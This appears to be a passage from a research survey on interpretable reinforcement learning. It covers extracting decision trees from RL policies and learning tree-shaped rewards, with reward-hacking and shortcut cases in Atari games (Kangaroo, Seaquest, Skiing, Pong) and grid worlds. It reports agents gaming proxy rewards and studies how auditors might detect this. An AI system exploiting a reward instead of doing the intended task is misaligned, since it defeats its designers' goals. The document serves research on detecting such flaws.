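The difference can arise without an exploit, but it can also hide the loss of one. Suppose a network earns 100 points per episode, including 5 from an exploit, and its clumsy moves keep it from earning another 20. A tree that drops both the exploit and the clumsy moves earns 115, a score that suggests an outstanding copy even though the exploit is missing from its rules. The auditor would learn more from the states in which the tree and the network disagree, which made up more than a fifth of the states in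 the power-grid test.

Copies can also add behaviour that the teacher lacks. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) extracted a tree from a network that balances a pole on a cart by applying a continuous force. Both policies kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in every test episode. But the network held the pole almost still with small, smooth adjustments, whereas the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, so the pole kept swinging. Anyone who read the tree as a description of the network would wrongly conclude that the network's control is jerky.

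### Who supplies the features

Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree was at most seven tests deep, partly because they gave it a feature they had designed themselves:

pole urgency = angle + K × angular velocity

K is a constant. The feature is high when the pole leans one way and is still falling, and closer to zero when it leans but is already swinging back. Like an oblique test, it replaces many single-feature tests in the tree. The formula comes from a standard type of controller, so the tree is easy to read partly because its designers already knew which information a good policy should use. Designing such a feature is harder for a network whose strategy nobody understands.

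For Atari, both of Kohler and colleagues' studies took a list of object positions from the game's memory. Qian and Zhao instead used a neural network to compress the screen into 16 unnamed numbers. The top test in one of their Ms. Pac-Man trees checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. As Qian and Zhao acknowledge, a person can follow this rule without knowing what it means. Lunar Lander's features are physical quantities such as vertical speed, so ReShap's trees for that game are much easier to interpret.

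A list of named features can also omit something the network uses, such as the oxygen gauge in Seaquest or, in another example from Kohler and colleagues, the walls in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the gauge, a tree may be unable to distinguish a submarine with a full tank from one that is about to run out, so its rules can't show that the network surfaces when oxygen is low.

Object detectors may miss the walls by treating them as background. A tree could still learn to turn at certain coordinates in a maze it was trained on. A reader would then see a turn with no apparent reason, and the rule would fail in a maze with a different layout.

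Omissions like these are especially likely to matter for reward hacking. People list the features they expect a good policy to need, while an exploit often depends on something they did not expect to matter. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) excludes the score and the timer from its object list for the game Boxing, since they seem irrelevant to throwing punches. If a network stopped fighting once it was ahead, or changed its tactics in the last few seconds, rules based on that list could not include the score or the time remaining as a condition.

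Giving agents named features doesn't prevent them from learning shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes tests on modified, often simpler versions of Atari games, using agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. These agents coped better than pixel-based agents with changes to a game's appearance, but they still relied on shortcuts that failed when its dynamics changed.

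### Errors in detecting objects

Most robots can't read object positions from memory, so they need a detector that finds objects in images. Grandien and colleagues measured how much this costs. They trained networks on either the true positions or the output of a detector that had learned without labels, and then extracted a set of rules from each network. These are the scores for the settings that gave the best rules with detected positions:

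| | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, true positions | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, true positions | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, detected positions | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, detected positions | 14.4 | 51.8 |

The detector made little difference to the rules' score in Pong but reduced it by more than 40 percent in Boxing, where most of the loss was already present in the network. The Pong result also overstates how well the method works, because the rules had negative average scores in the other three settings with detected positions.

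Detection errors can also make a readable rule false. In Skiing, which Grandien and colleagues used only to test the detector, the detector classified many trees on the slope as the player. A rule about the distance between the skier and the flag would look sensible, but the policy might be using the distance between a tree and the flag.

*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a milder problem in which the detector split one object into several parts. The policy learned to use the same part every time, and its performance barely dropped. A reader could not tell from the score that a feature labelled "enemy" referred to only part of the enemy.

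### Whether programs generalize better than networks

Several papers report that programs perform better than networks in situations absent from training. For example, the racing programs of Verma and colleagues finished four new tracks on which the networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined such results in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and concluded that much of the difference came from how the original researchers had trained the networks.

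In the racing task, they suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. The reward at each step was

β × (speed along the track) − (speed across the track) − (speed × distance from the centre line)

The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues reduced it to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete a lap. Ten of these also completed one new track, and nine completed the other. On the harder track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four completed both new tracks. The networks trained with β = 0.5 averaged 77 seconds per lap on the easier training track, slower than both the original networks and the program.

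Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search could find faster programs, those programs would fail on new tracks too. If they are right, the programs were more robust partly because they were worse at maximising the proxy reward. Similarly, a program might avoid reward hacking only because the search was too weak to find the exploit, and that protection would disappear as search methods improved.

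Rajabpour and colleagues next used Karel, a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The networks in the original study trained on small grids and mostly failed on 100-by-100 grids. Some of these networks saw the entire grid, while the programs could only check the squares next to the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view as the programs, plus its own last action. On the large grid, it got perfect scores on four of the five tasks, compared with two for the programs. Both almost completely failed the fifth task.

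On a parking task, the programs succeeded in 26 percent of training cases and 16 percent of test cases, which had tighter spaces. The networks' success rate fell from 86 percent in training to 18 percent in testing. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, but none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues still think that programs have an advantage on some problems, such as those that require a growing list of places to visit. They built a maze with few walls and used a language model to search for a program that solves it. The model found breadth-first search, which checks positions in order of their distance from the start. This program solved mazes of any size, while networks with memory succeeded about a tenth of the time. But the result comes from a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant positions.

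The Karel result suggests that a short list of features can prevent shortcuts by removing the information they depend on. This helps if the network itself receives the list. If the network receives the whole screen and only the tree receives the list, the tree may look free of shortcuts because it can't express them.

### The measurements side by side

Few of these studies report size, fidelity and return together. A blank cell in the table means the study did not report that measurement. High fidelity is possible on a complex task, but it can require a very large tree. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees had about 1,800 tests each, and 4,200 with a higher depth limit.

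| Task | Study | Size of the copy | Fidelity | Return of copy and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | | 488 and 500 |
| Pole balancing, continuous force | Al-Tamari and Kadour | up to 7 tests deep | | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | | 233 and 149 |
| Lunar Lander, tree | Qian and colleagues | | 78.0% | 45.6% of teacher's |
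| Lunar Lander, logistic regression | Qian and colleagues | one formula per action | 73.0% | 198.4% of teacher's |
| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | | 5,023 and 8,898 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | | 1,815 and 3,917 |
| Walker2d and Hopper | Kohler and colleagues | up to 64 nodes | | far below teacher's |
| Six of eight Atari games | Kohler and colleagues | 64 nodes | | equal to or above teacher's |
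| Road Runner, tree | Qian and Zhao | at most 153 leaves | 54.7% | above teacher's |
| Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression | Qian and Zhao | one formula per action | 82.9% | well below teacher's |
| Power grid | Dmitruka and Freivalds | 100 leaves | 78.3% | 5,584 and 4,530 |

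## Case reports: exploits found by reading extracted rules

A few papers describe flaws that people found by reading extracted rules, mostly in Atari games, and cite these discoveries as a reason to want readable policies. Benchmarks measure how closely the extracted rules match the original policy, but not whether anyone has found a flaw by reading them.

Some cases involve reward hacking and others a shortcut. Sometimes people already knew about the flaw, so the rules could only illustrate it. A suspicious rule also needs an independent check, because the extraction may have introduced something the network doesn't do.

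### Pong

The best-known case comes from Delfosse and colleagues, who also published the Skiing rule about the left flag. They call their agents SCoBots, short for "Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents". A SCoBot chooses its action in three steps:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, previous position, size and colour. In the experiments, these came from the game's memory.
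2. It calculates relations from a fixed menu of functions, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. It passes these quantities to an action selector, which picks the move.

The action selector starts as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which VIPER then distils into a decision tree. The selector receives only quantities that a person has named, and this restriction is the "bottleneck".

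In Pong, the tree chose a move by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles and seemed largely to ignore the ball. The researchers made sense of this odd strategy by examining the opponent, whose paddle is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide to where the ball is.

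This is a shortcut rather than a reward hack, because the reward for winning points is reasonable and the agent does win them. But the agent will play badly if the opponent stops tracking the ball.

The tree alone did not establish the shortcut, because the paddle test could have been an accident of the distillation, as could the similar test in INTERPRETER's Pong program. Delfosse and colleagues therefore ran their trained agents on altered versions of the game. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary pixel-based agents fell to about the level of random play.

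A network might fail against an invisible opponent only because its training included no such screens. The other alteration, LazyEnemy, avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible. The opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its height no longer indicates the ball's height while the ball approaches the agent. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) tested this version on pixel-based agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their average score dropped from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start scored 18.1, so the altered game can be learned.

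The SCoBots paper also used importance maps, often called saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that aims past its opponent. They were right that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they show only where the important pixels are, not how the network uses them. The same map is therefore consistent with both a sound player and one that shadows its opponent.

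The tree described an object-based agent, and nobody extracted rules from the pixel-based agents. The tree suggested which weakness to look for, and the altered games showed that the pixel-based agents had it too.

Pong agents rely on this shortcut to different degrees. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports that a pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15 on LazyEnemy, while the score of one trained with IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6. Two PPO agents that saw the objects with the background removed dropped from 18 and 19, both to 12. A rule extracted from one agent is therefore a poor guide to what another has learned, even in the same game.

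Delfosse and colleagues repaired their agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play against an invisible opponent and scored 17.5 in the normal game, up from 17.2.

Kohler and colleagues made a quicker repair to the Python program that INTERPRETER had extracted for Pong. One of the program's six tests used the opponent's height, which they replaced with the ball's height. Without retraining, the edited program played the normal game as well as before and no longer lost points on LazyEnemy. This showed that the one line had caused the program's weakness. But they already knew about the shortcut from the SCoBots paper, so they knew which line to look for. The edit also left the network from which the program was extracted unchanged.

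### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who starts on the bottom floor and must rescue her joey from monkeys on the top floor. The game awards points for punching monkeys, and trained agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. This is reward hacking because the score is supposed to reflect progress towards the rescue, but the agents earn a high score without attempting it.

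Delfosse and colleagues print part of a Kangaroo tree to illustrate the behaviour, but they base their argument that the reward is badly chosen on the game's documentation and scoring, not on the tree. After they added a reward for moving towards the joey, the retrained agents completed the level, which neither the original SCoBots nor the pixel-based agents did.

Anyone who knew that the joey was at the top could have found the problem without extracting rules, by recording which floors the agent reached. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) recorded this for agents trained with three standard algorithms, PPO, DQN and C51. The agents averaged between 13,854 and 14,822 points, but in 30 runs each they never reached even the second floor.

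The same paper complicates the usual explanation that punching simply scores more than climbing. Ye and colleagues also trained agents using hand-written logic, and some of these reached the top floor in every run. One of them, a C51 agent, scored 8,193. Switching from it to the ordinary C51 agent raises the score to 13,854 but lowers the share of runs that reach the top from 100 percent to zero, which meets Skalse and colleagues' condition for a hackable reward.

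But the DQN agent trained with logic also reached the top every time, and it scored 114,665. The first level restarts after it ends, so a good climber can presumably complete it repeatedly and keep collecting points. Punching therefore does not maximise this proxy reward. The ordinary agents kept punching because they never discovered how much they could score by climbing. Better exploration might fix this, but it would not help with the looping cleaning robot, whose exploit yields more reward than doing the task as intended. The rules alone can't distinguish these two situations, because they do not include the return of policies the agent never tried.

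### Seaquest and Skiing

Seaquest's manual tells the player to rescue as many divers as possible. Kohler and colleagues report that the game gives points for killing enemies but not for each diver saved, and that neither their network nor the program they extracted from it brought the collected divers to the surface. They added one line at the top of the program that moves the submarine up if the first diver's recorded horizontal position is above zero. With this change, the agent saved at least one diver in 98.5 percent of cases, up from 18.6 percent.

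The researchers already knew about this reward hack too, and the program only made it easy to repair. The measure is also lenient, because it counts an agent that saves one diver the same as an agent that saves ten, although the goal in the manual is to save as many as possible.

Seaquest would also be harder for a reader who does not know the game. The Pong tree contains a test that looks out of place, whereas the Seaquest program is missing a rule, which a reader can notice only if they already expect the submarine to take divers to the surface. Similarly, a reader would need to expect climbing in Kangaroo to notice that a tree never makes the kangaroo climb.

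One reward hack did apparently surprise researchers. Skiing is difficult for agents because the large reward for passing between the flags arrives only at the end of a run, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. Their agent learned to stop between the flags, so they added a second reward for speed. The paper does not credit the tree with exposing this exploit, which is easy to notice by watching the agent.

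### A shortcut in a grid world

Marton and colleagues did identify the problem by reading the rules, before any test. They used SYMPOL, which trains a tree without a teacher, on DistShift. In this small grid, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it.

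The tree solved the task consistently. When the researchers read it, they found that it had learned to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which in this grid means following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to get around lava or look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava to random positions, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree contained rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and it solved the altered grids.

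The rules described the shortcut, and the experiment confirmed it. This was hardly surprising, since DistShift was built to test for this type of failure. The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* presents the same case study, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

Marton and colleagues argue that an extracted tree would have been less trustworthy because extraction often loses information. That is a fair general point, but their DistShift results show little sign of such a loss. The trees they extracted from a neural network scored 0.952 and 0.954, compared with 0.951 for networks and 0.939 for SYMPOL. To check whether the trees used the same features as the network, someone would have to move the goal and see whether both got stuck in the same places.

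### Cases outside games

Comparable reports from driving, energy or medicine are hard to find. The fertiliser program contains no exploit, Craven did not establish whether the elevator tree's strange top rule was a fault, and the power-grid study reports no reward hack.

The nearest case may be Bastani and colleagues' unstable cart-pole policy, but that is an argument for verification more than for reading.

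The table compares the cases from games and grid worlds.

| Case | Type of flaw | Known before anyone read the rules? | What the rules contributed | How researchers confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | shortcut | no | pointed to the opponent's paddle | hid the opponent or made it stand still |
| Kangaroo | reward hack | yes, from the manual and the scoring | an illustration | checked whether agents completed the level |
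| Seaquest | reward hack | yes | an easy repair | counted how often agents saved a diver |
| Skiing, added reward | reward hack | no | apparently nothing | the skier stopped |
| DistShift | shortcut | the grid was built to provoke it | identified what the agent followed instead of the goal | moved the goal and the lava |

Rules led researchers to an unanticipated flaw only in Pong, and that flaw was a shortcut rather than one of the three reward hacks. This is consistent with rules revealing shortcuts more readily than reward hacks, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

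### Changing the game instead of reading the rules

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without extracting rules. HackAtari is a collection of altered Atari games, made by overwriting each game's memory while it runs because the source code is not public. This requires working out which memory cells to change. In Pong, for example, two cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing one has no effect, and the game overwrites it at the next step, so Delfosse and colleagues had to change the other.

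*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* used HackAtari to test agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations were meant to simplify the original games or change only their appearance. If an agent fails an easier version of a game, added difficulty can't explain the failure.

To check that the altered games were easier, the researchers recruited 128 people (another passage gives 134) to test 15 of them. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes, then played an altered version for another 15. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it introduced a new maze.

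The trained agents did much worse. Even the IMPALA agents, which coped best among the pixel-based ones, lost more than half of their performance on 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, agents trained with six algorithms scored between 27 and 34 in normal traffic. When the researchers stopped all the cars, which makes crossing trivial, five of the six scored less than 8, and three of those scored zero. Only the IMPALA agent still did well, scoring 35.

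This is strong evidence that something is wrong with the five agents, but it doesn't identify the cause. They might wait for a particular car to pass before moving, or they might fail on any screen that stays still. A readable policy could narrow this down. If its rules made the chicken step forward only when a nearby car had just moved past, the reader would know which feature to change next.

A drop in score is also not always due to a shortcut. In the version of Kangaroo without monkeys or falling coconuts, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to zero. People averaged 12,200 on this version. In the earlier *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on it from the start, and these scored zero too. The agents could not climb to the joey, but the drop in score does not show that learning to punch monkeys was the cause.

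In those earlier experiments, which had as few as three players per game, people averaged −13.7 on normal Pong and −12.2 on LazyEnemy. The PPO agent's −12.6 on LazyEnemy was therefore close to the human average. Its drop in score still suggests a shortcut, because the agent had been winning easily before the opponent's behavior changed, while people played about equally badly on both versions.

Reading rules requires named features and a policy that a small decision tree can represent. Altering the environment works on any policy, including a network that sees only pixels, but someone has to choose a useful alteration and be able to make it, which is easy in a simulator and much harder with a real power grid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* argues that altering the environment is the only way to demonstrate explicitly that a black-box agent relies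 on a shortcut. Pong supports this, but it also shows why rules are useful. Researchers had trained agents on Pong for about a decade, and the idea of making the opponent stand still came from reading a decision tree.

Altered games are less helpful for finding reward hacks because the hacks already occur in the original environment. To catch one there, the designer needs to measure the intended result, such as the floors recorded for Kangaroo.

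### Building rules into training

Another option is to use rules to prevent an exploit instead of searching for it afterwards. Ye and colleagues call their version Hybrid Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning, or H2RL. It was the source of the Kangaroo agents that climbed to the top. During a first stage of training, the agent has two parts:

- A set of logical rules picks a subtask, such as "climb up", from the objects on the screen. A small policy trained in advance for that subtask then proposes an action.
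- An ordinary neural network proposes an action from the pixels.

A third component decides how much weight to give each part. The probability that the agent takes action a is

π(a) = β × π_logic(a) + (1 − β) × π_network(a)

where β is between 0 and 1 and can change from one moment to the next. If β is 0.8, the rules mostly control the agent, and the network learns from situations it would never have reached alone. For DQN and C51, the rules instead collect experience from which the network learns. In the second stage, the researchers remove the rules and train the network further by ordinary reinforcement learning.

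The rules don't have to be very good to be useful. Used alone, they reached the top floor of Kangaroo in only 30 percent of runs, but the DQN and C51 networks that learned from them got there every time. After the second stage, the PPO-based agent scored 131,842 in Kangaroo, while ordinary PPO scored 14,592. In Donkey Kong, another game in which early rewards distract agents from the goal, the scores were 216,793 and 4,536. The first stage brought no clear benefit in Seaquest, where the pretrained PPO network scored 1,802 and ordinary PPO scored 3,247. Ye and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest rules or subtasks may have been poorly designed.

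They also trained a PPO agent that received the list of objects as well as the pixels, but no guiding rules. It scored 14,247 in Kangaroo and never reached the third floor. Named features make a policy easier to read, but in this experiment they did not stop the agent from hacking its reward.

H2RL does not replace detection. Someone must already know what the agent should do and be able to write it as subtasks, which is possible for Kangaroo because the goal is in the manual. The finished policy is again a neural network that nobody can read, and the second stage rewards it only for points, so it could in principle learn a new exploit. An auditor would still need to check it, but could compare its behaviour with the intended behaviour described by the first-stage rules.

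### How many exploits readers miss

Case reports describe exploits that readers found, so they cannot show how often readers miss one. Suppose researchers read 100 decision trees extracted from agents that hack their rewards and notice the exploit in five. Those five would make good case studies, but the other 95 would go unreported because the researchers would see nothing wrong with them.

The HackAtari results give a rough indication that readers miss flaws in extracted rules. The 2025 tests included SCoBots with decision trees. Their performance dropped by less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games that people also played, which implies larger drops on the other six. The SCoBots paper had described only a shortcut in Pong and a badly chosen reward in Kangaroo, so some of the remaining failures may come from unreported flaws in readable trees. This is weak evidence, because the two papers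 cover different sets of games, a drop doesn't always mean a shortcut, and it is unclear how closely anyone had read most of the trees.

The readers in the published cases were also unusually well prepared. The people who found the Pong shortcut had designed the features, trained the agent and extracted the tree, and they knew Pong well enough to recognise that a player should watch the ball. None of the papers reports how long the reading took or how many odd-looking rules turned out to be harmless, both of which someone auditing an unfamiliar policy would want to know.

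To measure how often readers miss an exploit, researchers need to know the policies' flaws in advance and not tell the readers about them.

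## Experiments on models with a known flaw

In most of the experiments below, the investigators either knew what was wrong with a model before they read its rules, or knew the correct answer and could compare the rules with it. They could therefore count failures as well as successes. But because they read the rules themselves, their results can show whether a flaw appears in the rules, not whether someone who didn't suspect it would notice.

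None of these experiments involved planting a reward hack in a policy and then extracting rules from it, although researchers have planted exploits in language models. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from models that are not policies.

### Rewards in the form of a tree

Instead of writing a reward by hand, designers can show people pairs of recorded runs, ask which is better, and train a model to give that run more reward. An agent then trains on this model's output, so the learned reward is a proxy reward like any other. The model is usually a neural network, so nobody can tell what it rewards by reading it.

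*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) represents the reward function as a decision tree. Each leaf holds a single reward, which applies to every step that reaches it. The algorithm uses comparisons between runs to estimate each run's overall score, divides that score evenly among the run's steps, and fits a tree to the resulting step rewards.

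Dividing the score evenly gives a step credit for occurring in good runs even if it did nothing to make them good. In one task, a car had to drive to a goal, and the comparisons came from a survey of 62 people. Agents trained on the resulting reward sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes made no move towards it. This behaviour revealed the problem, and the tree served only to explain it. The tree's top tests rewarded being close to the goal, but others penalised leaving a narrow horizontal band and rewarded facing away from the goal. In the recorded runs, the car had always started facing right, so most of the successful runs had the goal straight ahead and rarely left the band.

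In a Lunar Lander experiment, one person compared runs while the agent was learning. The first reward tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed, and the agent learned to come down fast and crash. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of comparisons over a longer stretch of training, which gave the person time to react to such behaviour. The second tree penalised falling faster than a certain speed, and the landings became softer. A reader could have spotted the missing speed condition in the first tree without watching a crash, though nobody tested this.

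*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compares a learned tree with the reward it was supposed to recover, in a task where one simulated jet chases another. A program that knew the true reward formula supplied the comparisons used to train the tree. The formula uses four features, and the best tree, which had 17 leaves, tested all four. It included the altitude limit of 50, below which the formula gives a large penalty, and the agent broke this limit in only 8 of 500 runs. But the tree missed the ideal distance between the jets, which is 20, because it tested no distance below 43.3. It also tested features not in the formula, such as how fast the gap between the jets was changing.

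The agent trained on this tree still scored slightly better on the true formula than agents trained on the formula itself, so its return did not reveal the error. A reader could find the error in the tree, but only if they knew that the distance should be 20.

Using a tree also made the agents somewhat worse than using a neural network. A loss of 0 percent means an agent did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 100 percent means it did no better than acting at random. Across three flying tasks, the median losses were 12, 4 and 5 percent with trees and 0, −3 and 1 percent with neural networks.

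### Soft tests and the training loss

These trees need named features, and the algorithm has to grow them again from scratch when new comparisons arrive. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained reward trees by gradient descent, which also works on images. Their tests are soft, like those in Silva and colleagues' differentiable policies. For a state x, a test sends the state to the left with probability

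p(left) = σ(β(w · x + b))

The weights w and the constant b are learned. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger β makes the decision sharper. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf, and the reward for the state is an average over all the leaves:

r(x) = sum over leaves of P(leaf) × reward at that leaf

To train the tree, Kalra and Brown add up the rewards over each of two runs, A and B. If the totals are R(A) and R(B), the model's probability that a person prefers A is

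e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the run the person preferred. If run A totals 12 and run B totals 10, the model gives A a probability of 88 percent. The loss is 0.13 if the person preferred A and 2.13 if they preferred B. Gradient descent changes the tests and the leaves to reduce the loss over all the pairs.

After training, the tree can either keep averaging over all leaves (the soft version) or use only the most likely leaf (the hard version). The hard version lets a reader trace each reward to a few yes-or-no decisions.

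### A cart-pole reward that ignored the cart

In Kalra and Brown's cart-pole task, the pole has to stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. They recorded a random policy in runs of 200 steps, which continued even after the pole fell. A program then marked as preferred whichever run had more steps that met both conditions. A random policy usually drops the pole long before the cart gets near the edge of the track, so the cart's position hardly ever affected which run was preferred.

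They trained a tree with three tests and four leaves on these comparisons. The state had only two features, position and angle, so they could plot each test's routing probability for every combination of the two. The tests depended mostly on the angle, and none captured the limit of 2.4 units.

They then trained agents on the tree, on a neural-network reward learned from the same comparisons, and on the true reward. These are the average scores out of 200, first with the cart starting near the centre and then with it starting between 2.35 and 2.45 units away:

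| Reward used for training | Start near the centre | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

With the usual start, the hard tree produced a perfect score, so checking the score would not have revealed the fault. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment". The neural-network reward also failed at the edge, which suggests that the fault came from the recordings, not from using a tree.

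The learned reward in this experiment relies on a shortcut, the pole's angle, because the angle was enough to predict the preferences in the recordings. An agent can therefore hack the reward by balancing the pole while rolling off the track, which earns a high learned reward but fails the task.

The result shows that a flaw can be visible in a readable reward even when the policy's score is perfect. But this was an easy case because the tree had only three tests and two inputs, and Kalra and Brown had written the program that preferred carts on the track, so they knew which condition to look for. The flaw was also an omission, like the missing rule in the Seaquest program, and a reader who didn't know about the edge of the track would have had no reason to notice it.

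### Breakout and Beam Rider

Kalra and Brown also trained trees on video frames from the Atari games Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. People can't easily interpret a test on thousands of pixels, so for each test Kalra and Brown sorted recorded states by how likely the test was to send them down the left branch, then looked at the states at both ends of the order.

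In Breakout, the states at one end had many missing bricks and those at the other had few. The tree rewarded missing bricks, and Kalra and Brown found no evidence that it recognised the ball hitting a brick, which is what scores points. Missing bricks usually track points, because each hit removes a brick. However, an agent rewarded at every step for bricks that are already gone could in principle break some and then stall. Kalra and Brown don't report this, and describe the agents' behaviour as apparently aligned under normal conditions.

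The Beam Rider tree had a more serious fault. One of its tests gave a reward of 1 to states in which the player seemed about to hit an enemy, and 0 to states in which the player had just hit one. Destroying an enemy and losing a life both produce a yellow flash, and the tree had apparently learned to associate the flash with low reward. Agents trained on this reward moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired.

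Agents trained on an earlier neural-network reward, called T-REX, did the same, but the problem became apparent only after each agent had trained for 10 million steps. Kalra and Brown could see from the tree that something was wrong before they trained any policy.

Of the experiments with reward trees, this one comes closest to finding a reward hack by reading the trees. They indicated a fault, and the agents' later behavior was consistent with it. But interpreting the trees meant looking at a few screens and guessing which difference mattered, and the paper doesn't report how many plausible guesses were wrong. The trees also worked less well as rewards. With the best and worst quarters of the scores excluded, the T-REX agents averaged 255 points and the best tree-trained agents averaged 95.

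### Reading the reward instead of the policy

Kalra and Brown argue that a readable reward is more informative than a readable policy. Rules extracted from a policy show what triggers an action, but not the objective behind it. A reward also keeps its meaning if the robot's body or the environment's dynamics change, whereas a policy is tied to the conditions in which it was learned.

In the cart-pole task, an agent that would avoid the edge and one that wouldn't can take exactly the same actions if the cart never gets near the edge. The trees extracted from the two agents could then be identical, even though the agents were trained on rewards that differ in an important way.

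But the method works only if the reward is learned as a tree. Many of the rewards in earlier examples were written by hand, and those are often readable already. The looping cleaning robot's reward was easy to understand, and its designers still didn't foresee the loop. Someone reading a reward can see what earns points but still has to work out which behaviour will earn the most.

Reading the reward would not have helped with CoinRun either, because that reward was correct.

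Training good agents also conflicts with keeping the reward readable. Kalra and Brown found that the soft version generally produced better agents on the Atari games, probably because the hard version gives too little guidance. But a reader who follows the most likely path through a soft tree sees a different reward from the one that trains the agent. Larger trees are also harder to interpret. In a grid world made of images of digits, a tree with three tests was easy to interpret when the digits went from 0 to 3. For the digits 0 to 9, Kalra and Brown used a tree with 15 tests. Agents trained on its soft version earned 97 percent of the best possible return, but they found it hard to say exactly how the tree sorted the digits.

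More recently, researchers working on language models have tried to make rewards readable without trees. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) proposes rewards built from named concepts. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward that shaped a trained model, so the reward doesn't have to be readable from the start. It tests the reconstruction using five reward models known in advance.

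### Trees fitted to known mistakes

Sometimes people can recognise a bad action without being able to write a rule for it. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, fit a tree to such judgements. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a trained agent and label its state-action pairs as desirable or undesirable.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the state and the action. The tests come from a "grammar", a list of useful quantities such as differences and averages.
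3. Read the tree, and correct it if necessary.
4. Retrain the agent with a penalty whenever the tree classifies its action as undesirable.

The penalty multiplies a positive reward by a number between 0 and 1 and divides a negative reward by the same number. If that number is 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of −1 becomes −10.

Carmel and Katz tried this on three agents. Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over a network, sometimes slowed down when conditions were nearly perfect. A traffic-light agent gave green lights to empty lanes while cars waited in others. An agent that played the game Snake turned away from an apple with no obstacle nearby. Retraining reduced these mistakes by about 60, 89 and 93 percent respectively. The first two agents earned at least as much reward as before, and the Snake agent's reward fell by about 1.5 percent.

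The trees were very accurate, but they mostly recovered the definitions used to label the data. For Aurora, Carmel and Katz had looked for cases with very low latency in which the ratio of packets sent to packets received was below 1.2 in all ten recent readings. The resulting tree was more than 99.5 percent accurate, and the thresholds on its main path were 1.195 and 1.2. The method can therefore turn labelled examples back into a rule, but labels from an expert who had no rule in mind would be a harder test.

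Unlike an extracted policy, these trees take the action as an input and classify it as bad or not. They don't predict when the agent will choose it. Predicting that would require fitting another tree to the states alone, with "the agent makes this mistake here" as the label.

A shallow version of a tree can omit a rare condition, as the Snake tree shows. Its first three levels reached 94.8 percent balanced accuracy, which gives good and bad actions equal weight. They depended mainly on the snake's direction, its chosen move and the position of the apple. Obstacles appeared only deeper in the tree, presumably because few examples had an obstacle nearby. A person who read only the top levels might conclude that turning away from the apple is always wrong, even when a wall is in front of the snake.

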